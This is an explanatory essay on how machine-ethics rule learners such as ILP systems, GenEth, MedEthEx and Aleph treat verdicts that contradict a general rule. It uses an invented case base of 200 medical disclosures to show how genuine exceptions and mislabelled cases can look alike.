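# Telling genuine exceptions from mislabelled cases when learning ethical rules

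## How a rule learner meets a verdict that does not fit

Machine ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make computer programs judge or choose actions by ethical standards. Some researchers write the standards into the program by hand. Others collect descriptions of cases that people have judged and let a program work out general rules that reproduce the judgments. This collection is a *case base*, and each case in it has a *verdict*, the recorded judgment that the act is wrong or permissible.

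The approach has trouble when most verdicts follow a simple rule but a few do not. A *deviant verdict* is one that contradicts the general rule. It may be right because the case is a *genuine exception*, a kind of case where the rule does not hold, for a reason that people can state and apply to new cases. Or it may be a *mistaken verdict*, one that the judge would withdraw on reflection or that somebody recorded wrongly. The program has to either write an exception or disregard the verdict, and the verdicts alone may not show which is right.

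Many of these programs use *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical if-then rules from examples and background knowledge. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend it for ethics because judged cases are scarce and people need to be able to read the learned rules. MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth are ethics systems that use ILP, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies it to legal decisions.

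### What the learner receives and returns

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes the standard form of the task, in which the learner receives background knowledge and two sets of examples. The background knowledge, B, contains facts that describe the cases. For instance, `disclosure(d17)` means that in case d17 a doctor passed on something a patient had said in confidence, and `consent(d17)` means that the patient agreed to this. B can also contain general rules, such as the rule that a parent's agreement counts as consent for a small child.

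The examples are the verdicts. If the learner has to define *wrong*, its positive examples, E⁺, are the acts that judges found wrong, and its negative examples, E⁻, are the acts they found permissible ("positive" has nothing to do with approval). The learner returns a *hypothesis*, H, which is a set of rules. In the strictest version of the task H must meet two conditions, where ⊨ means "logically entails":

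- for every e in E⁺, B ∪ H ⊨ e
- for every e in E⁻, B ∪ H ⊭ e

Together, the rules and the background must prove that every act the judges found wrong is wrong, without proving this of any act they found permissible. A hypothesis *covers* a verdict when it gives the case the same verdict. The learner needs no separate rules for permissible acts because ILP usually makes the closed world assumption, under which anything the program cannot prove counts as false. If the program cannot prove that an act is wrong, the act counts as permissible.

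A simple hypothesis might contain a single rule:

```
wrong(X) :- disclosure(X), not consent(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so under this rule a disclosure is wrong if the patient did not consent. If judges found a disclosure permissible even though the patient had not consented, the rule proves a negative example and breaks the second condition.

The learner searches only within a *hypothesis space*. Whoever sets up the task defines this space by listing the features that rules may mention and the forms rules may take. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes a learner in which this list generates a finite set of rules, and any subset of them is a candidate hypothesis. Twenty permitted rules give more than a million candidates. ILASP looks for the shortest candidate that covers every example, measuring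 length by the number of individual conditions and conclusions. A feature missing from the list cannot appear in any learned rule, however well it would explain the verdicts.

### Wrong unless abnormal

According to Dyoub and colleagues, it is common understanding that ethical rules are default rules, meaning that they tolerate exceptions. A logic program can express such a rule with an extra condition, by custom named `ab` for "abnormal":

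```
wrong(X) :- disclosure(X), not consent(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- threat(X), victim(X).
```

A disclosure without consent is now wrong unless the case is abnormal, and a case is abnormal if it involves both a serious threat and an identifiable victim. The operator `not` is *negation as failure*, meaning that `not ab(X)` is true whenever the program cannot prove `ab(X)`. Suppose the file on case d1 states only that it is a disclosure. The program can prove neither consent nor abnormality, so it concludes that d1 is wrong. If somebody then adds that the patient had threatened to kill a named neighbour, the program can prove `ab(d1)`, so `not ab(d1)` fails and the program no longer concludes that d1 is wrong. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because new facts can remove old conclusions.

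The drawback of this convenience is that negation as failure treats anything unrecorded as false, so a missing note about the threat would have left d1 wrong. It can also produce rules that fit the examples for poor reasons. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) gives an example with two birds that fly, and a penguin and a cat that do not. An older learner, FOIL, concludes that a thing flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule fits all four examples but also implies that a stone flies. The paper's own learner, FOLD, returns the rule most people would give: birds fly unless they are abnormal, and penguins are abnormal.

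*Answer set programming* (ASP) is a logic programming language built around negation of this kind. A program can have one solution, several or none, and each solution, called an *answer set*, is a consistent way of settling which statements hold. The two rules about disclosure yield exactly one answer set for any given file, since `wrong` depends on `ab` but `ab` does not depend on `wrong`. Rules that depend on each other can yield several. Law and colleagues had ILASP learn from observations of three coins that a coin shows heads if it does not show tails, and tails if it does not show heads. That program has eight answer sets, one for each way the coins can fall. ILASP also lets each example have its own small set of facts, which suits a case base, where each verdict belongs to a separate description.

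### A case base of 200 disclosures

As an example, an invented case base contains 200 disclosures of a patient's confidential information, each with a single verdict. In 100 cases the patient consented, and the judges found all of these disclosures permissible. In the other 100 the patient did not consent, and 95 are recorded as wrong and 5 as permissible.

| Consent | Serious threat | Identifiable victim | Patient abroad | Cases | Verdict on file | Correct verdict |
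|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | either | no | 100 | permissible | permissible |
| no | no | no | no | 75 | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | no | no | 10 | wrong | wrong |
| no | no | yes | no | 10 | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | no | 3 | permissible | permissible |
| no | no | no | yes | 2 | permissible | wrong |

The learner never receives the last column. Three of the five deviant verdicts are genuine exceptions, because the patient had made a serious threat and the doctor could identify a victim. Neither condition was enough on its own. The other two verdicts are mislabelled. They concern the only patients in the case base who were abroad, and the form for such patients had its answer boxes reversed, so the file shows "permissible" where the judges meant "wrong".

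The exception has a basis in medical practice. The American Medical Association's code of ethics makes consent the general rule, but lets a physician disclose information to someone able to mitigate the threat when the patient will probably inflict serious physical harm on an identifiable individual. The code also permits other disclosures without consent that the example leaves out, such as those to other health care staff and those the law requires. California law also refers to a serious threat and an identifiable victim. The California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006) shielded psychotherapists from liability for failing to warn of or protect from a patient's violence, except where the patient had told them of a serious threat against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The version that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025 keeps that exception. The statute concerns liability,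 not ethics, but it shows that people state and apply this exception as a rule.

### What can become of a deviant verdict

A learner's simplest option with any of the five is to leave it uncovered and treat it as an error. Cropper and Dumančić point out that most ILP systems allow this, because the strict conditions on H do not account for mislabelled examples.

The learner can instead explain the verdict by a general exception, which will also apply to cases that nobody has judged yet. To find one, FOLD first builds the default, adding at each step the condition that best separates positive from negative examples. If the rule still covers some negative examples when no further condition helps, FOLD swaps the two sets, so that the leftover negatives become the positives, and runs again to find a rule for them. It puts any rule it finds under a new `ab` predicate and adds the matching `not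 ab` to the default.

When FOLD finds no such rule, it lists the examples by name. Shakerin and colleagues added the fact that something called `jet` flies to their bird examples, with no other information about it. FOLD returned the rule about birds and penguins and a separate clause under which X flies if X is in the list `[jet]`. A one-off entry like this reproduces the recorded verdict and doesn't affect any other case. A learner can write one only if its hypothesis space allows it. In the coin example, the hypothesis space included statements about named coins, and once Law and colleagues had ruled out tails for coin c1, ILASP kept its general rules and added the fact `heads(c1)`.

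The deviation may also come from a feature missing from the description. Jets do fly, and the jet example, which Shakerin and colleagues present as noisy data, looked like noise only because the background knowledge didn't include what a jet was. In a later example they added the facts that certain things are planes and that some planes are damaged. FOLD then learned that planes fly unless damaged, so a rule covered the jet, which had previously been listed individually.

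Some learners can invent new predicates, but an invented predicate only rearranges recorded facts and cannot supply a missing one. Cropper and Dumančić show how a system that has only *mother* and *father* can define *parent* and so shorten its definition of a grandparent. But if the forms in the running example had no boxes for threats and victims, the three genuine exceptions would have the same description as the 75 ordinary wrongful disclosures, and no rule could tell them apart.

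### Why an exception and an error affect induction alike

In the file, the three genuine exceptions and the two mistaken verdicts are all marked "permissible" where the general rule gives "wrong". A learner that must cover every case therefore needs longer rules to accommodate either group. *Experiments with noise filtering in a medical domain* (Gamberger, Lavrač and Grošelj, 1999) uses the word *noise* for both errors and correct examples of some rare kind, because the two have the same effect on induction. One of its filters, tested on the records of heart patients, relies on that effect by looking for examples whose removal shortens the shortest hypothesis that fits all the rest. Removing either the three cases with a threat and a victim or the two patients abroad would permit a shorter hypothesis.

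Shakerin and colleagues hope to do better by looking for a pattern that the learner can describe, which they say exceptions may follow and noise does not. This is reasonable for random errors, such as a tired judge occasionally ticking the wrong box. It fails for the patients abroad, because the reversed boxes left a pattern as clean as the genuine one. Every disclosure without consent that involved a threat and a victim has the verdict "permissible", and so does every one that involved a patient abroad.

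Systematic errors also occur in practice. *Small Disjuncts*, a research summary, describes work by Danyluk and Provost on diagnosing faults in a telephone network. Rules that each covered few cases were necessary for high accuracy there, even though they had a relatively high error rate. Learning failed when the data were noisy. Danyluk and Provost attributed this to the difficulty of telling noise from true exceptions and to errors of measurement and classification, which often occurred systematically in that field.

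### Rare cases and dissenting judges

Warnings that a learner may lose "minority" verdicts conflate two situations. The verdict may concern a rare kind of case, even though every competent judge might agree on it. Or the case may be ordinary, and the verdict may come from a judge whom the others outvoted.

The three genuine exceptions are a minority in the sense that they are rare. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995) found that wrong labels, missing features and small training sets can all make a learner err more often on rare cases than on common ones. The example contains no dissent, since each case has one verdict. In practice, whoever compiles the data often removes dissent before learning starts by keeping only the majority's label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises this practice for treating disagreement as noise and so silencing minority perspectives.

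HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, shows how much can be lost in this way. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, report that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the contested posts in the test set, all the workers found the post harmful and disagreed only on whether it was "hateful" or "offensive". The workers also marked the words that decided their labels, and in 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed between "hateful" and "offensive", the marked words overlapped by more than half. This is evidence against careless reading, since people who had skimmed the post would be unlikely to pick out the same words. A worker could still have misunderstood the labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three workers, a two-to-one split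 could reflect one person's misreading.

Collecting more cases of the same kind can show whether a rare verdict holds up, but it does little to settle a dissent, which may persist however many cases the judges see.

### Discarding a principle, entrenching a mistake

A learner that treats a genuine exception as an error discards the principle behind it. In the running example, it would learn that disclosure without consent is wrong, with no exception for threats, and apply that rule to the next patient who threatens a named person. The loss is easy to overlook because the rule still agrees with nearly all the recorded verdicts. Cleaning data before training carries the same risk. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear altogether when a filter removes suspected errors.

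In construction robotics, *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examined a filter that drops images when software has low confidence in its estimate of a worker's posture. Kneeling and deeply bent workers made up about 2% of the remaining images. Four separate checks indicated that such workers passed the filter at only 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of others, though nobody has yet verified these checks by hand on the rejected images. The most obvious check was useless because it sorted the rejected images by the same posture estimates that had caused the rejection. When comparable errors were added to reliable estimates, a similar share came out as kneeling or bent. The audit needed clues that did not depend on those estimates, such as the shape of the box around the person. Similarly, if a verdict is rejected from an ethical case base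 because it disagrees with the general rule, that disagreement cannot also be used to prove that the rejection was right.

The opposite failure is to entrench a mistake by writing an exception for it. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave eleven language models 600 problems in which a default rule clashed with the facts of several small artificial worlds, and asked each model for one formula stating which objects are abnormal, meaning exceptions to the rule. A formula that marks everything abnormal would remove any clash, so Batzoglou also counted how many exceptions each formula made beyond the minimum possible. On new worlds, that surplus roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the task. In the version where a formula had to work however the unknown facts turned out, formulas that had passed on the original worlds often failed on new ones. The observed facts in these worlds contained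 no errors, so false verdicts can only add to the difficulty.

Reducing one failure tends to increase the other. FOLD-R++, a successor of FOLD that appears in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025), prunes exceptions that seem unnecessary, which may remove rare but genuine ones. Khan and Belle's *Abnormal Predicates* instead introduces an abnormality predicate that covers all the exceptions to a rule. If some verdicts on file were mistaken, such a method would presumably cover those too. In the running example, it could add a second clause to the genuine one, `ab(X) :- abroad(X)`. This clause is short, readable and consistent with every verdict on file, but it would permit doctors to disclose the confidences of any patient who is out of the country.

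## Requiring the rules to fit every verdict

The strictest way to treat deviant verdicts is to require the rules to fit all of them. Whenever the general rule disagrees with a verdict, the learner must change the rule, add an exception or, if its hypothesis space allows, list the case by name. A learner that applies a penalty for each verdict its rules don't fit is just as strict if the penalty is infinite. The ethics systems that Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built since the 2000s work this way. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) require every principle to cover all positive cases and no negative ones.

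### Duties as numbers

GenEth learns which of two actions is ethically preferable in a given type of dilemma. In one dilemma, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car's automatic system can either take control or leave the driver in charge. An ethicist names the features that matter and rates how far each is present in each action, using positive whole numbers for presence and negative ones for absence. Each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it. GenEth represents an action only as a list of duty values, which are positive where the action satisfies a duty and negative where it violates one.

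In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, and the ethically preferable action is to leave the driver in charge. In case 2, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control.

| | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Respecting driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1, leave driver in charge (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
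| Case 1, difference | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Case 2, take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2, leave driver in charge | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 2, difference | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The learner receives only the differences, which are the better action's values minus the worse one's. These differences are the positive cases, (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2). Reversing the subtraction gives the negative cases, (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2).

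A principle is a set of alternatives, each of which sets a lower bound for every duty. If Δdᵢ is the first action's value on duty i minus the second's, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the bound that alternative j sets for that duty, the first action is preferable when

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₘ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₙ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₘ,ₙ)

GenEth starts with one alternative and the lowest possible bounds, here (−2, −2, −2), which cover everything. It then raises the bounds until they exclude every negative case. With only case 1 on file, raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, because the positive case has a value of 2 for autonomy and the negative case has −2.

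Case 2 contradicts this principle. Its positive case has −2 for autonomy and fails, and its negative case has 2 and passes. GenEth goes back to the lowest bounds and tries again, but no single alternative can cover both positive cases without also covering a negative one. Whenever raising the bounds leaves a positive case uncovered, GenEth adds another alternative for it. The result is that an action is preferable if

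- Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or
- Δlane ≥ 1.

Roughly, the car should respect the driver's choice unless taking control would do more to keep it in its lane. A single verdict created this exception. After six cases, the principle has five alternatives, and GenEth's graph links four of them to one case each and the fifth to two.

### Which mistakes would block a perfect fit

Some sets of verdicts rule out a perfect fit. Because an alternative sets only lower bounds, one that covers a case also covers any case with equal or higher values on every duty. A principle that fits everything therefore exists exactly when no negative case equals or exceeds a positive case on every duty. (If none does, each positive case can have an alternative with its own values as the bounds.)

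Suppose the ethicist had mistakenly recorded in case 2 that the driver should stay in charge. The positive case would then be (0, −2, 2), which the principle from case 1 already covers, so there would be no sign of the mistake.

A mistaken verdict in case 1 would be easier to catch, because taking control there has nothing in its favour. GenEth infers from the verdicts whether a duty is to maximise or minimise a feature, so it would propose a duty to minimise respect for the driver's autonomy. The ethicist sees the proposed duties in a confirmation window and would presumably object. Strict fit can expose a verdict that prefers an action with no advantages, but it is much less likely to expose a mistake about how to weigh one duty against another, the kind of judgment that makes a case a dilemma.

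### Contradictions and new features

GenEth also checks for cases that have the same description but opposite verdicts. Anderson and Anderson hold that an action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical, an assumption related to what philosophers call supervenience. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the description omits. The ethicists then have to name a new feature or rate an existing one on a wider scale.

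Two more of the driving cases show how this can uncover a real distinction. In case 3 the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. In case 5 the driver is far above the limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. If the ethicist had rated only autonomy and speed, each on a scale from −1 to 1, the difference between taking control and not taking it would have been (−2, 2) in both cases, but with opposite verdicts.

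The actual descriptions avoid the clash in two ways. Case 3 includes a duty to prevent imminent harm, and leaving the driver in charge scores 2 points higher on it. Case 5 rates speeding on a wider scale, so taking control scores 4 points higher there. Either change alone would have been enough to fit both verdicts, but they lead to different rules. With only the new duty, the car would take over from anyone who is speeding unless a life may depend on it. With only the wider scale, it would take over from drivers far above the limit, including those on their way to a hospital.

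The same procedure can also produce a false distinction that preserves a mistake. Suppose the ethicist enters a second weaving driver, with the same ratings as in case 2, and clicks the wrong verdict. GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist may notice the slip. But any two real situations differ in some way. If the ethicist trusts both verdicts and remembers that the second car had passengers who would have been alarmed by a sudden takeover, keeping passengers calm can become a duty. On this duty, leaving the driver in charge then scores 2 higher than taking over in the second case, and the same as taking over in the first. The contradiction disappears, and the car will leave a weaving driver in charge whenever there are passengers on board.

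This repair is logically no different from the one for the hospital run, since each adds a feature that restores the fit. The ethicists could tell them apart by entering more cases with passengers and checking whether they accept what the principle implies. GenEth can give some help by suggesting what type of case might refine the principle further.

### Four verdicts in MedEthEx

MedEthEx, an earlier system described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), shows how much can depend on one verdict. It was designed to advise health workers whose patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and a refusal that is either fully autonomous or not give 18 possible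 combinations. The system trained on four of them, shown here with the differences in favour of the better action.

| Case | The patient refuses | Better action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a life-saving antibiotic, for long-held religious reasons | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
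| 3 | chemotherapy that would add some months of life, in denial of having cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learned four alternatives from these four cases. Under the resulting principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The principle also covers the other 14 combinations. Anderson and colleagues based the correct actions on the intuitions of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and of their project's ethicist.

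A simpler principle would multiply each duty by a fixed weight and add up the results, but no weights can reproduce these verdicts. Let the weights be a for harm, b for benefit and c for autonomy. Case 1 requires 3c > 4(a + b) and case 3 requires a + b > c, so 3c > 4c and c must be negative. But case 2 requires c > b and case 4 requires 2b > c, so b and c must both be positive. A learner restricted to weights would have to leave at least one verdict uncovered. Alternatives with lower bounds can fit all four verdicts, but that flexibility also lets them fit mistaken verdicts.

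Case 4, the man with the facial growth, is a good example. If its verdict were "accept", a principle under which the worker challenges a refusal only to prevent harm would fit every verdict. The verdicts on the other 17 combinations are compatible with either version. The clause about a severe loss of benefit therefore rests entirely on case 4, and the principle's success on other cases cannot show whether that verdict is right.

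Anderson and colleagues do expect to revise the principle. If it misclassifies a new case, the training module modifies the clause responsible. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of going back and forth between principles and judgments about cases. But Rawls also allows revising a judgment to fit a principle, whereas here only the principle changes.

### The Ethical Turing Test

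To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave ethicists the same dilemmas as the machine and counted how often the answers matched. Their Ethical Turing Test had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched.

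About 60% of the questions were training cases. GenEth is guaranteed to reproduce its training verdicts, so these questions don't measure how well the principle extends to new cases. They do test whether other ethicists accept the verdicts GenEth learned from, which is a useful check for mistakes. The 17 dissenting answers were spread over 11 questions, and the majority agreed with the system on each of these.

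The meaning of the 17 answers is less clear. Anderson and Anderson believe that clearer wording would raise the score. They also observe that refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx handles, was the most contested of the four domains, and they describe it as ethically sensitive. Both observations suggest real disagreement more than bad wording. Some answers could also reflect a training verdict that most members of a small panel happened to share but would withdraw on reflection. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the number of matching answers. Anderson and Anderson also did not plant a wrong verdict among the training cases to see whether the test would catch it.

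### Revising the rules one verdict at a time

Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi also use ILP, but they avoid numerical duties because they doubt that anyone can grade a duty's importance from 2 to −2. Their rules refer directly to facts about the case. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, they used a learner called XHAIL to produce rules for judging customer service staff. In one example, an employee praises a product as environmentally friendly when this has no bearing on the customer's question. From three unethical answers and two acceptable ones, XHAIL learned that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant.

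Dyoub and colleagues criticise statistical learning for not distinguishing exceptions from noisy data. Their own set-up does not distinguish them either, because its rules must explain all five examples, so none can be treated as noise.

XHAIL has to relearn everything from the full set of cases whenever a new one arrives. For a customer service chatbot, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, therefore switched to ILED, which keeps a running hypothesis and revises it when a new verdict does not fit. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, give the clearest example, with five answers about cosmetic and slimming products:

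1. The first answer calls a hair-removal product healthy, with no certificate to support this. It is unethical, and ILED's first rule is that every answer is unethical.
2. The second makes an unsupported claim about weight loss and is also unethical. The rule stays as it is.
3. The third makes no such claim, has a certificate and is acceptable. ILED narrows the rule to answers without a certificate.
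4. The fourth makes a claim and has a certificate. It is acceptable, and the rule already agrees.
5. The fifth has neither claim nor certificate and is acceptable. ILED narrows the rule again, to answers that make a claim without a certificate.

Here each contrary verdict was right and improved the rule. The same happened in the 2019 example, where one answer both exploited the customer's emotions and spread a false belief. A later answer that appealed to emotion without spreading a false belief was acceptable, so ILED learned a rule that prohibited only spreading false beliefs. With so few cases, a learner that ignored contrary verdicts would have missed these distinctions.

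But ILED would also have had to fit a mistaken verdict, because its revisions must account for all past examples. *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (2014), which introduced the system, leaves the handling of noise to future work. Suppose the fifth answer had made an unsupported claim and the trainer had marked it acceptable by accident. Its description would match those of the first two, and since the rules could mention only claims and certificates, no permitted rule would fit all three verdicts. If the rules could also have mentioned whether an answer gave a price, and only the mislabelled one did, ILED could have fit the verdicts by making unsupported claims acceptable when they come with a price.

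The chatbot's program does include a constraint that no answer can be both ethical and unethical. The constraint keeps its conclusions consistent but does not check the verdicts, which come from what Dyoub and colleagues call competent ethical judges.

In a later system, one person gives all the verdicts. In the scenario in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a care-home resident asks a robot called Hal to fetch another resident's insulin, and Hal consults Robin, its "ethical teacher". XHAIL receives six observations. In three, the insulin's owner is recorded as not diabetic and taking the insulin is labelled acceptable. The other three lack this record, and taking the insulin is labelled unethical. The learned rule forbids taking insulin from anyone not known to be free of diabetes, so a gap in the records makes Hal more cautious. There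 is no second judge to disagree with Robin, but if Robin had mislabelled one of the six observations, no rule that Hal was allowed to learn would have fitted them all.

In the most recent work in this line, *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) propose a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience and illustrate it with medical cases. They suggest that such norms may evolve over time. If so, an old verdict and a new one could conflict on identical cases without either being a mistake, and a learner that must fit every verdict would need a way to discard the old one.

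### Leaving contested cases to people

Anderson and Anderson's general answer to worries about unreliable verdicts is that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they extend this to any matter without a current consensus. They expect consensus to be common in the areas where autonomous machines will work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ over which features matter, their degree or their relative weight.

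Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is itself a choice. The driving dilemma supports this objection, because a car that declines to decide leaves the driver in charge, which is one of the two options in dispute. The objection is weaker against an advisory system like MedEthEx, which can hand a hard case back to the health worker.

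Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence is indirect. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions.

A further difficulty is deciding what counts as consensus. Anderson and Anderson treat a majority in the Ethical Turing Test as a consensus, which they find on all 28 questions. This standard lets the machine decide some cases on which competent ethicists disagree, but requiring unanimity would keep it from deciding 11 of the 28, or 39%. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, which both Andersons later co-wrote with Awad and colleagues, does not depend on ethicists agreeing. It suggests asking the public about short scenarios in which values conflict and extracting principles from the answers. The public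 will presumably be divided on many of these, so somebody would have to reduce the answers to one verdict per scenario before a strict learner could use them.

Even if everyone accepted the Andersons' restriction, it would deal only with disputed verdicts. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, or agree on the right one and have somebody record it incorrectly, as happened with the two patients abroad in the running example. No judge disagreed about those patients, so a rule against deciding contested cases would not have excluded either error.

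### A perfect fit to the 200 disclosures

A learner that must cover all 200 verdicts in that case base can do so by adding both exceptions to the general rule, the genuine one for a threat to an identifiable victim and the false one for patients abroad. Because the case base is invented, these rules can be compared with the correct verdicts as well as the recorded ones.

| Rules | Recorded verdicts covered | Correct verdicts covered |
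|---|---|---|
| General rule only | 195 | 197 |
| General rule and genuine exception | 198 | 200 |
| General rule and both exceptions | 200 | 198 |

The middle row has the correct rules, but requiring the rules to fit every verdict excludes them because they do not cover two of the recorded verdicts. Preferring simpler exceptions does not help either, because the false exception has one condition and the genuine one has two.

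The mislabelled cases would have been easier to notice if the forms had recorded less. Without the patient's location, the two cases would have had the same description as the 75 ordinary wrongful disclosures, and the learner would have found no rules that fit. Somebody would then have had to check the files. They might have discovered the reversed boxes, or they might have trusted the verdicts, noticed that both patients were abroad and added that as a feature. When the forms include that feature, no contradiction appears, so nobody has a reason to check the files.

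More evidence does not solve the problem for a strict learner. Suppose the clinic replaces the faulty form, and the next ten disclosures without consent about patients abroad, none involving a threat or a victim, all receive the verdict "wrong". These ten verdicts conflict with the earlier two but cannot override them, because a strict learner must fit all twelve. It will find no acceptable rules until somebody corrects the old verdicts or supplies a feature that separates them from the new ones, such as the date. With the date, the learner could fit all 210 verdicts by adding an exception that let doctors disclose the secrets of patients abroad until the new form arrived.

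## Setting a coverage threshold

A learner can avoid writing exceptions for mislabelled cases if it is allowed to accept rules that contradict a few verdicts. Many ILP systems build their hypothesis one rule at a time and accept each rule that meets a *coverage threshold*, the minimum accuracy or number of cases that the user sets. Verdicts that contradict an accepted rule stay uncovered, and the learner writes no exceptions for them.

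An experiment in Quinlan's *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* gives some idea of how much this tolerance helps. The learner FOIL had to work out which chess positions with two kings and a white rook are illegal, using features too crude for any simple exact definition. After training on 100 positions, two earlier systems reached 77.2% and 33.7% accuracy on new positions, while FOIL, which accepts approximate rules, reached 92.5%. Its accuracy rose to 99.4% after training on 1,000. All the labels were correct, though, so the experiment tested how FOIL copes with poor descriptions rather than with false verdicts.

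### The noise settings in Aleph and Progol

Srinivasan, in *The Aleph Manual*, describes an ILP system that repeats four steps:

1. Aleph picks a positive example that no rule covers yet.
2. It builds the most specific rule that covers this example, usually one with a great many conditions.
3. It searches among subsets of those conditions for the rule with the best score.
4. It adds that rule to the hypothesis and removes the examples the rule covers.

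Four settings determine which rules are acceptable in step 3. Here p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples a rule covers.

| Setting | What it fixes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `minacc` | least accuracy, p/(p + n) | 0 |
| `noise` | greatest n | 0 |
| `minpos` | least p | 1 |
| `minposfrac` | least p as a share of all positive examples | 0 |

Although the default minimum accuracy is 0, the default for `noise` lets no rule cover even one negative example. For Aleph to accept the bare rule in the running example, that disclosure without consent is wrong, the user would have to raise `noise` to at least 5 and keep `minacc` at or below 0.95. Because `noise` is a count, it doesn't grow with the case base. If the clinic collected another 200 cases in the same proportions, the bare rule would contradict ten verdicts and fail at a setting of 5, although its accuracy would be unchanged.

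The first two settings only help with acts that are recorded as permissible but that the rule classifies as wrong. The opposite mistake, such as recording a disclosure with consent as wrong, gives Aleph a positive example that no good rule covers. With `minpos` at 1, Aleph can add that single case to the hypothesis as a fact. Srinivasan suggests setting `minpos` to 2 to prevent this.

Aleph grew out of a version of Progol, an older system whose noise setting is a percentage. (Progol also weighs errors against the length of the hypothesis, a form of compression, according to Imperial College London's *Progol* page.) Turcotte (1999), in *Parameters setup*, shows how a user might choose the percentage when learning rules about protein folds. He tried 0, 10 and 20% noise in combination with two other parameters, and settled on 20% because that combination gave the smallest total of rules and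 unexplained examples. This is a sensible way to get a compact hypothesis, but it favours higher noise limits, because they let each rule cover more contrary examples. It also cannot show whether those examples were mistakes. In an ethical case base, the same procedure would favour a setting because it let rules cover genuine exceptions.

### FOIL's stopping rule

FOIL starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time to exclude negative examples. Quinlan limits this process by comparing, in bits, the length of the rule with the length of a message that identifies the examples the rule covers. FOIL may not add a condition that would make the rule longer than the message.

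Each condition takes 1 bit to show whether it contains "not", plus log₂ of the number of available features, plus log₂ of the number of ways to fill in the variables. For a rule with m conditions, FOIL subtracts log₂(m!) from the total because their order doesn't matter. *Induction of Logic Programs*, by Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, describes a version in which the message for a rule that covers k of N examples takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose k items from N.

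When this limit stops FOIL from extending a rule that still covers some negative examples, FOIL keeps the rule if it is at least 85% accurate. FOIL also stops looking for new rules when none fits within the limit, and it warns the user that the definition is imperfect. In one of Quinlan's tests, FOIL had to tell westbound trains from eastbound ones. Its rule covered three of the five westbound trains, and the limit ruled out a further rule for the other two, even though they were correctly labelled. An older program, INDUCE, covered all five with two rules, one of which used a feature INDUCE had constructed by counting the cars.

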